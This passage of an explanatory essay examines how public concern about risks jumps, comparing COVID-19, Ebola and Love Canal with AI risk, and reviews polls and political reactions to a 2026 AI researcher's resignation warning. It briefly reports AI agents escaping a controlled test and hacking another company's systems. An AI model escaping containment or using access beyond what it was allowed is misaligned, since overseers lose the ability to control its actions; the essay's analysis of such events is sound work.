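People can also overreact without any social influence. In experiments reported in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times as high. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) notes that the same inattention to probability can lead people to ignore a real risk entirely. If so, the calm in February 2020 and the panic over apples may both have happened because people sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and jump from one to the other.

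### Are false alarms common, and who decides that they are false?

Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics of precaution had called unnecessary regulation, and agreed that only four were unnecessary: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a blight that did not return. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the science was still unsettled in another third. One of their main sources for the cases was a book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, which Kuran and Sunstein also relied on for Love Canal and Alar.

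However, the count of four understates how often the public has been wrongly alarmed. It includes a case only if regulators acted and scientists later had high confidence that the risk was absent. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm that led many British parents to refuse vaccination for their children, but it is not counted because no government restricted the vaccine.

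Researchers also disagree about what counts as an overreaction. Some argue that experts and lay people have "rival rationalities", with experts counting deaths and lay people considering other factors as well. A resident of Love Canal might reasonably object more to a risk that a company had left under her house than to an equal risk from her own cigarettes. Kuran and Sunstein accept that governments should respect such judgements if people still hold them once they know the facts, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating power stations. But they suspect that lay people's apparently richer view of risk is often the product of a cascade.

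Their remedies are meant to slow governments down until the facts are known. Outside scientists would review the evidence for new rules, and agencies would compare costs and benefits. A congressional committee would rank risks, and a public website would list the best estimate of each. They also recommend anonymous polls, which could reveal doubts that people hide in public. More tentatively, they defend laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about food, though they admit that such laws could deter true warnings.

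Some of these proposals could have been dangerous in early 2020. A rule that makes officials wait for reviewed evidence protects the public from another scare like the one over Alar, but it delays the response to a virus whose cases double every three days. A website giving the best estimate in mid-February might have reassured people, since the superforecasters' estimate was 3%. The proposal to compare costs and benefits best fits Alexander's argument, provided officials count small chances of very large losses.

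### Ebola in the United States

American fear of Ebola in 2014 was easier to judge at the time, because doctors already knew that the virus spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill. At the end of September, a hospital in Dallas diagnosed the first case in the country, in a man who had travelled from Liberia. Two nurses who treated him caught the disease. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were worried that they or their family would be exposed rose from 32% in early October to 41% in mid-October.

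That was slightly more than the 36% who worried about COVID-19 in February 2020, when Gallup asked a very similar question. The two nurses were the only people to catch Ebola in the United States. Some increase in worry was reasonable, since their infections showed that a modern hospital could fail to contain the virus. People may also say they are worried about something they consider very unlikely. But using these polls to rank the two diseases would have put them in the wrong order.

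As in the threshold models, the same facts can lead to either widespread calm or widespread alarm. Kuran and Sunstein give examples from the 1990s, when Americans feared nuclear power much more than the French did, and Europeans strongly opposed genetically modified food that Americans ate without much thought.

The size of a jump in concern is therefore a poor guide to the size of the danger. A jump is still some evidence that a danger is serious, if serious dangers are more likely than minor ones to cause jumps. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible dangers are serious, and that concern jumps for 8 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 minor ones. A danger that has just caused a jump then has a 31% chance of being serious, compared with 10% before. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they show that a jump can be a good reason to investigate even when most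 jumps are false alarms.

### How long does concern last?

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) proposed that American concern about domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first a problem is bad, but only experts and interest groups notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage they realise what they would have to give up to solve it. In the fourth, some become discouraged, others avoid the subject or get bored, and interest declines as a newer problem takes over. Finally, the problem enters a long period of little attention, with occasional returns of interest.

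Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle, most likely those that harm a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are no longer exciting. COVID-19 fits these conditions better than it first appears to. Everyone could catch the virus, but most of those who died were old or already ill. It spread through work, travel and socializing, which nearly everyone values, and by the summer it was no longer new.

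People stayed at home less in May 2020 although the danger had not gone away, which also suggests that concern does not closely track danger. From late May, protests over the police killing of George Floyd took up much of the news. In January 2021, COVID-19 killed more than 3,000 Americans a day, well above the peak of the previous spring, but people stayed at home less than they had in April 2020.

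Downs's issue-attention cycle is hard to refute, which is one reason for caution. Its stages can last any length of time and attention can return at any point, so most records of rising and falling interest will match it. COVID-19 clearly departs from the cycle in one respect. Downs thought conditions are usually at their worst before the public notices a problem, but the pandemic was at its worst long after the public had noticed it.

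In the threshold models, hysteresis keeps people concerned about a problem after it has shrunk, which is nearly the opposite of Downs's expectation that they lose interest while the problem remains. The pandemic evidence on staying at home supports Downs, but a fall in precautions does not rule out hysteresis, because fatigue can end a precaution even where hysteresis is present. In the earlier worked example, concern stood at 96% when the net evidence *h* was −2.5, and it would collapse if fatigue lowered *h* by a little over 0.9.

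Love Canal is a better example of concern that lasted. In polls in 1987 and 1988, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, years after the EPA had found no contamination at Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein think that people with doubts gained nothing by voicing them, and that younger people learned the accepted story. The ranking was not necessarily a mistake, because some other waste sites were dangerous.

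The two cases may differ because staying concerned takes more effort in one than in the other. Avoiding friends and restaurants is a daily burden, while telling a pollster that toxic waste is a serious problem takes almost no effort. Laws and agencies also keep going without much public effort. Downs observed that programmes created at the height of concern almost always survive, and that problems which have been through the cycle get more attention on average than those the public has yet to discover. If effort explains the difference, hysteresis should be easier to find in opinions and institutions than in tiring daily precautions.

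## Is AI risk like COVID-19 in February 2020?

Some people who compare AI with COVID-19 in February 2020 mean that AI will soon transform daily life, and that the change will take only weeks, as it did with the virus. Others mean that most people underrate AI now and that their concern will jump.

In the threshold models, public concern can jump while a danger grows slowly, and a sudden danger may arrive before concern has time to grow. Evidence that AI is spreading gradually through the economy is therefore a reason to doubt that its effects will be sudden, but not a reason to doubt that public concern could rise suddenly.

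### The fire-alarm argument

The debate about how concern over AI might grow is older than the pandemic. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people would never get a clear public signal that it was time to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as a person.

Yudkowsky started from the smoke-filled room, where, in his reading, the people who stay seated are uneasy but afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false, but it creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. He thinks no achievement in AI can do the same, because someone can always argue that the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they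 also learned that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would notice AGI coming. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. When a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered.

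Yudkowsky picked these cases knowing how they ended, and he acknowledges that many people who said "fifty years" turned out to be right. The cases show that confident experts can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often that happens.

Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, replied that even real fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people who do leave, for example in schools and dormitories, are often following instructions an authority gave them in advance.

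Grace thinks groups usually escalate their response to danger gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Concern about the ozone layer, genetic engineering and climate change grew this way, without any single event that settled the matter. Grace includes COVID-19 among these cases, because concern came in waves and people never fully agreed on how much caution was right.

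The polls from early 2020 mostly support Grace. Worry rose in stages, and Republicans were still catching up in April. But the mid-March closures and cancellations were like an alarm in that they gave people a public reason to stay at home that did not depend on their own judgement.

In a reply to Grace on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, a reader of *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that alarms are rare but thought this strengthened Yudkowsky's point. The reader's reason was that ways of creating common knowledge are hard to set up, so most dangers have none. Grace and Yudkowsky therefore differ mainly on whether people can manage without an alarm. Even Grace suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late.

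### Different lessons from the same month

In 2020, people who worked on AI safety asked what the pandemic implied for a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes very powerful over years instead of days. A slow takeoff should let society learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. COVID-19 offered similar advantages. Governments had experience of SARS, and Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, yet most failed to stock up on protective equipment or build enough testing capacity.

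Others were less discouraged because most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast for a technology that takes years to mature. But a danger that develops slowly may never produce the sense of crisis that makes governments hurry.

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) drew a more hopeful lesson. He compared warning people about AI to "yelling about covid in Feb 2020". He had spent the end of that month in despair because nobody seemed to care, but within weeks the country had locked down. He concluded that early worriers like him had underestimated how strongly society would react.

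Aschenbrenner didn't think this reaction would be enough without better research. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, while 100,000 or more worked on machine learning as a whole. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* extended his comparison with the pandemic to policy. One loud camp had wanted indefinite lockdowns and another had wanted no restrictions, but he thought it was better to speed up vaccines and rely on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. For AI, he proposed a similarly intensive programme of alignment research instead of either banning advanced AI or racing ahead.

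The comparison reached a mass audience in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published the essay *Something big is happening in AI* online. Shumer (2026) writes that a few people were talking about a virus overseas in February 2020, and that about three weeks later the whole world had changed. He thought AI had reached the same stage, when warnings seem overblown. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* cites reports that the essay was viewed more than 80 million times. But Shumer told an interviewer that his core message was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, which is very different advice from Aschenbrenner's.

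Shumer's picture of February 2020 is also misleading. By the middle of that month, most Americans knew about the virus and many were concerned, but they lacked urgency. If concern about AI is at a similar stage, surveys should find many people who are worried but do little about it, rather than many who have never heard of the problem.

### Will AI's effects arrive suddenly?

Most of Shumer's critics disputed the claim about sudden effects. Coogan, who hosts the technology talk show TBPN, criticized the comparison in *AI Is Not Covid* on the day Shumer appeared on the show. According to TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026), the hosts argued that COVID-19 threatened everyone at once, while AI will affect one sector after another. They also cited new figures showing that the United States had added more than 130,000 jobs, twice as many as forecasters expected. The job figures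 are weak evidence about AI, because total employment can rise while one occupation collapses.

In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón added that a virus spreads regardless of what institutions do, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, liability rules and slow purchasing decisions. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with Shumer that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but called his essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

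These are good reasons not to expect AI to empty the streets within three weeks. Pavón also made a point relevant to sudden concern, remarking that COVID-19 did not need a 5,000-word essay to convince people it was real. But many people did need persuading. In mid-March 2020, most Americans still thought the news media had exaggerated the risks.

### The argument for sudden concern

*Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, a LessWrong post, gives a fuller argument that concern about AI could jump. According to the post, most people have not yet taken in the danger because they picture the chatbots they already know, but evidence of the danger will grow as AI improves. Once people see a system that pursues its own goals over long periods, some will be alarmed and will then alarm their friends. The post suggests that concern about COVID-19 spread in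 much the same way.

Each step is plausible, but the two dangers differ in ways that affect all of them.

#### Evidence without a case count

In March 2020 everyone could follow the same daily counts of cases and deaths. The counts were flawed, but even people who disagreed about the danger could see them rising. AI has no agreed measure of danger. Tests of what AI can do are a poor substitute, because a more capable system may be more dangerous, more useful or both.

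People have also repeatedly changed their minds about what an AI achievement means. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists playing chess and Go, passing as human in conversation, creating art and driving cars as feats that many once thought would show AGI was close. AI systems have now done all of these, but most people did not take them as signs that it was imminent.

A calculation shows why such evidence may move people so little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near. They put the chance that a computer would have beaten the best Go players by now at 90% if AGI is near and 60% if it isn't. The computer's victory should raise their estimate only to 14%. Now suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a virus is spreading in their town. They put the chance that the local hospital would fill up at 90% if the virus is spreading and 3% if it isn't. A full hospital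 should raise their estimate to 77%. Both people reason correctly, but the full hospital is much stronger evidence because it would be unlikely if the virus weren't spreading.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, published in 2017. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset who were asked about every task instead of every occupation gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky takes this gap as a sign that the researchers had no real basis for an estimate. A reader suggested that the first group gave a longer estimate because they had just dated a series of increasingly difficult occupations and felt obliged to put "all occupations" after them.

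The disagreement has continued as AI has become far more capable. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, said that AI had reached the singularity, the point at which it surpasses humans. He did not think this meant the end of the world. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported an expert's objection that a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, did not prove that the singularity had arrived.

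#### Have people overlooked the danger or judged it small?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reviews polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about humans losing control of AI. It also draws on a June 2025 survey of roughly 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

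This resembles February 2020, but people worry about many problems that never become urgent to them. When people are asked about important problems, they also name current ones more readily than future ones, as Yeager and colleagues found with global warming.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. The paper draws these reasons from research on other subjects and does not test whether they explain attitudes to AI.

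A simpler explanation is that people have heard the warnings and think a catastrophe is unlikely, as several of the surveys cited in the paper found. If so, concern will not jump just because people start paying attention, since they would need new evidence to change their minds.

AI also helps its users, whereas the coronavirus helped nobody. A person who uses a chatbot every day has a reason to hope that it is safe, and hundreds of harmless experiences that seem to confirm it. Those experiences may well feel like evidence, but people can learn little from them about what a more powerful system might do.

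#### What kind of event would alarm people?

The LessWrong post predicted that people would worry once AI systems could act by themselves. By early 2026, many could. According to Pavón, Shumer's main evidence was that he could tell an AI what to build, walk away and come back to finished work. This shook Shumer, but his critics saw a useful tool.

Visible harm has had a clearer effect. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings, including an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement on the risk of extinction. Searches rose in late August 2025, after news reports of people who had died by suicide following conversations with chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low.

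This is evidence about attention, not belief, but it suggests that concern about AI could jump without most people becoming more worried about a global catastrophe. They might instead demand protection for children or jobs. Laws written in response could still help with larger dangers, for example by requiring companies to report accidents, but they might not.

Harm from AI may also be confined to one group, whereas COVID-19 could infect anyone's parents. If AI eliminates work for illustrators first, illustrators will hear about it from each other, while an accountant may know only one person affected. In the network models, one concerned contact is often not enough to make someone else concerned.

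Many of the most vocal people also have something to sell. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches". TBPN Digest noted that Shumer's own business builds on other companies' AI models. A claim that AI is about to change everything is weaker evidence if the speaker would profit from it even if it were false. Early in the pandemic, some politicians had reasons to play the virus down, but hardly anyone gained by exaggerating it.

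#### Would the people who are alarmed convince others?

The LessWrong post attributes the speed of the change in 2020 to a few very worried people who urged others to worry too. The evidence from that spring is less clear about how much people influenced each other.

People may imitate each other less over AI than they did over COVID-19, partly because there are few precautions to copy. In March 2020 people could see friends cancelling dinners, and they protected themselves by doing the same. They can't lower their own risk from AGI by staying at home. People mostly express concern about AI through opinions, petitions and votes, which others notice less often than an empty restaurant. But holding an opinion is not tiring, so once people are worried about AI, their concern might last longer than their caution about COVID-19 did, just as fear of toxic waste persisted after Love Canal.

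Fear of embarrassment could also slow the spread of concern, though Grace thinks people can reduce that fear. Someone who is afraid of looking foolish can point to evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement. In a survey by Grace and others, for example, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Grace also expects people to speak more freely in small groups. If 500 people were split among a hundred rooms instead of sitting in one auditorium, a few rooms would probably empty at the first smell of smoke, and the others might follow.

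Embarrassment works differently once an issue becomes political. Grace observes that people who voice a fear their own side shares get support from that side, and mockery only from opponents whose opinion they don't value. This helps concern spread within one camp and hinders it in the other. A reader of the LessWrong post predicted that Democrats would move towards AI safety and Republicans towards faster development. The post's author worried about such a split too, and pointed out that public belief in climate change once fell while the evidence for it was growing.

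### Which arguments persuade people?

If visible evidence is scarce, concern may depend more on arguments. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

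Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to existential risk, ranking it fourth out of six themes.

The method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes minds. Respondents always had to choose a least compelling message, so one theme would have come last even if all six were highly persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, and mental health scored low largely because of one of them, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real.

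Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

A stronger test would be to ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, show a random half of them an argument, and ask everyone again a few weeks later. Lammers and colleagues did something similar for COVID-19 with their note about exponential growth. Such a note would be harder to write about AI because there is no agreed measure of the danger for people to misjudge.

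An argument could matter even if it convinced very few people. In simulations by Wiedermann and colleagues, a small committed minority could bring in nearly everyone else who was willing to act. But most people in that model were already willing in principle, and most of the public may not be willing to support drastic limits on AI.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who work on AI policy use the term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which the relevant people are concerned enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. These might include monitoring all large data centres or halting development of more powerful systems.

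A risk awareness moment can happen without a tipping point, because concern that rises steadily will also reach the necessary level eventually. It can also happen without involving the whole public. The heads of a few companies could agree on safety rules after becoming worried, whereas a national law would need officials and perhaps voters to be worried too.

One possible trigger is a warning shot, an accident or act of misbehaviour by an AI system that does limited harm but reveals a larger danger. Many people assume that governments will do nothing about the largest risks until there is a warning shot. The early COVID-19 deaths in Wuhan, Italy and New York were a warning to other places, but an advanced AI system might do nothing alarming until it did something irreversible.

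Suppose that accidents serious enough to serve as a warning happen at an average rate of *a* per year, and that an irreversible disaster has a constant rate of *b* per year. The chance that a warning comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If society then needs *T* years to put safeguards in place, the chance that it gets both a warning and enough time is

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × exp(−*bT*).

With one warning every five years on average (*a* = 0.2), a disaster rate of 5% a year (*b* = 0.05) and three years to respond, the chance is 69%. If people recognise only half of the accidents as warnings, it falls to 57%. If recognisable warnings are no more common than disasters, it is 43%. These rates are invented, and the formula is probably too optimistic because it assumes that *b* stays constant, while the risk of disaster may rise as AI becomes more capable.

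A warning would not guarantee a good response either. Governments might be unable to design and enforce new rules in time, or might decide that the benefits of AI justified the danger. Rival countries might want to slow down but not trust each other to do so.

Some people think a warning shot is unnecessary because concern about AI has grown without a catastrophe, and politicians have a personal reason to care about a danger that could kill everyone, including them. The usual reply is that abstract predictions rarely move people as much as vivid events do. Fiction sometimes takes the place of an event. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, for example, influenced opinion about nuclear war. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the film worked because viewers knew the images of Hiroshima and many older people had lived through the bombing of cities; nobody has comparable memories of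 AI.

### Preparing for a jump, and the fear of backlash

If concern rises within weeks, there will be little time to work out what to do. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a brief period when a problem has public attention, a workable proposal is available and the political mood is favourable. In Kingdon's account, successful advocates usually have their proposal ready before the window opens.

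Grace argues that preparing early lets people take precautions without looking frightened. A university official who writes a fire-safety rule ahead of time does not look frightened, and neither do the students who later follow it. Grace therefore recommends choosing measurable warning signs for AI in advance, along with the precautions that should follow, and getting respected authorities to endorse both. For example, a company might agree that if a model passes a certain test, outside experts must examine it before release. Such an agreement would serve as a fire alarm, but it would work only if someone had the power to enforce it when the company would rather release the model without the examination.

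Downs observed that programmes created at the height of public concern almost always survive. A poorly designed law passed at such a time could shape AI policy for decades, which makes preparation even more important.

Raising the alarm too early also has risks. After prominent scientists and company heads warned of extinction in 2023, some people who shared their concern worried that the message had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI were still twenty years away, by 2028 the public might have seen many benefits, some moderate harms and no catastrophe. Politicians who had taken the warnings seriously would look silly, and it would be harder to persuade them again as the danger became acute. The proposed remedy was to say clearly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive.

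Others thought this fear was exaggerated, since AI would keep producing startling results and nobody would conclude that the concern had been unfounded. But startling results can also reassure people if they are mostly useful. Even well-judged warnings will often look like false alarms, but people who state a probability when they warn can at least defend their record later.

Alarm could also lead to the wrong policies, because a sudden rise in concern would make strong action easier whether or not it was wise. The LessWrong post expresses the hope that a frightened public would push the government to take control of AGI projects and run them responsibly. But the same fear might slow American companies enough for Chinese ones to catch up, and both sides might then neglect safety to win. The post describes this as speculation.

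## What happened to public concern about AI in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and warned on the social platform X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next day the warning had more than 100 million views, and politicians in the United States and Britain responded within about 48 hours. Polls show little sign that most people changed their minds, although the reaction looked like the jump in concern that some people had been expecting since the pandemic.

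### Opinion before the resignation

Most Americans already expected AI to do harm, especially to jobs. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% thought AI would mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% said in a March Quinnipiac University poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. These increases took about a year or more.

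Fear of extinction from AI was no higher than in 2023. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth.

| Survey dates | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

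The first figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov repeated the question that November. The others are from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov (2026). The fall in 2024 is larger than chance would normally produce. YouGov found concern rising again between March and June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned. Concern can therefore change by several points without a famous event.

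In another survey from 2023, YouGov found that 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Everyday use doesn't seem to reassure people much, though frequent users may also hear more about the dangers.

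### The summer's break-outs and the resignation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems without either company knowing at first. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced break-outs about a week apart. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

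In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In early September Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was becoming hard to control. Coxon resigned a few days later.

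Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him calling the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

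He also wrote that other people in the industry, including executives and senior researchers, choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Kuran's term for this is preference falsification.

Some of Coxon's colleagues then openly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

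Critics replied that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their value and to invite rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Coxon had an unusually good answer to this. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares in the company. He still had shares in OpenAI, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety so far. He feared that the race would force companies to cut corners later. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the future.

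Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most important question: what people were supposed to do. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon did favour agreements between American companies to pace development, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier to reach. He also thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. But only companies and governments could carry out these proposals, not a worried reader.

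### How politicians and companies responded

The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg notes that no earlier warning had brought such a quick response from both left and right.

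Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for slowing down in an essay, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported pacing development. *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about a poll discussed below, adds that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. It also notes that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down together could look like illegal collusion between competitors.

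Action came more slowly. President Trump rejected Sanders's proposal because he wanted the United States to lead in AI. By 20 September the federal government had done little, and the House of Representatives was on recess until November. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

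In early December, the companies were still discussing how to pace development. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that on 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game the measure OpenAI had suggested.

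### Why this warning travelled further than earlier ones

Others had given Coxon's warning before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. He put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". His message got about a million views in two days, while Coxon's got more than 150 million in about the same time.

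Views measure how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people read or believe it. Even so, the difference is large enough to need an explanation. Lichtenberg offers two, which could both be true.

The first is that disputes over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had already turned people against the industry. Several pollsters found that opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. By September, 64% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

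People who fear a higher electricity bill don't necessarily fear extinction, but they may be more willing to listen to someone who accuses AI companies of recklessness. The timing fits this explanation less well than it seems to, though, because Shumer's essay drew a reported 80 million views in the same month that Sharma's warning drew about a million. The public's mood was the same for both, so it can't explain why one spread so much further. Shumer's essay also shows that a huge audience isn't enough to bring a response from politicians like the one in September.

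Lichtenberg's second explanation is an availability cascade. Under this explanation, chance events early on, such as which large accounts happen to share a post, could determine whether it reaches a million people or a hundred million. This fits the rare large cascades in Watts's simulations. But the explanation would have fitted just as well if Sharma's post had taken off and Coxon's had not. Testing it would require data on who passed the post to whom, because the same number of views could come from a few large accounts or from long chains of friends.

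Circumstances had also changed since Leike resigned. At that time, no company had announced that its models had broken into other organisations' computers. Coxon's colleagues also supported him in public while still working at Anthropic, so people who might have dismissed one departing employee heard the same thing from several insiders within a day. If a surprising claim spreads only when people hear it from more than one source, as Centola and Macy argued, this support could have helped Coxon's warning spread much further.

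### Did people become more worried?

Attention certainly rose. By 20 September, 69% of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but many had clearly heard about the calls.

Finding out whether beliefs also changed requires asking the same question before and after the event. Three pollsters did this, but two of the comparisons cover much longer periods than the episode.

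| Pollster and question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

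The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since pollsters began asking the question in March, but it may not reflect any real change. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. That range allows for a smaller rise but rules out a jump like the one in early 2020, when Gallup's measure of worry about COVID-19 rose by 24 points in about four weeks.

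Quinnipiac's figure hardly moved either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) itself describes the result as little changed since March.

However, neither question is about extinction. Someone could read Coxon's post, become much more afraid of what AI might do in ten years, and still give the same answer about its effect on society today. The YouGov question is closer to what Coxon was warning about, and the answers to it changed much more.

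### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

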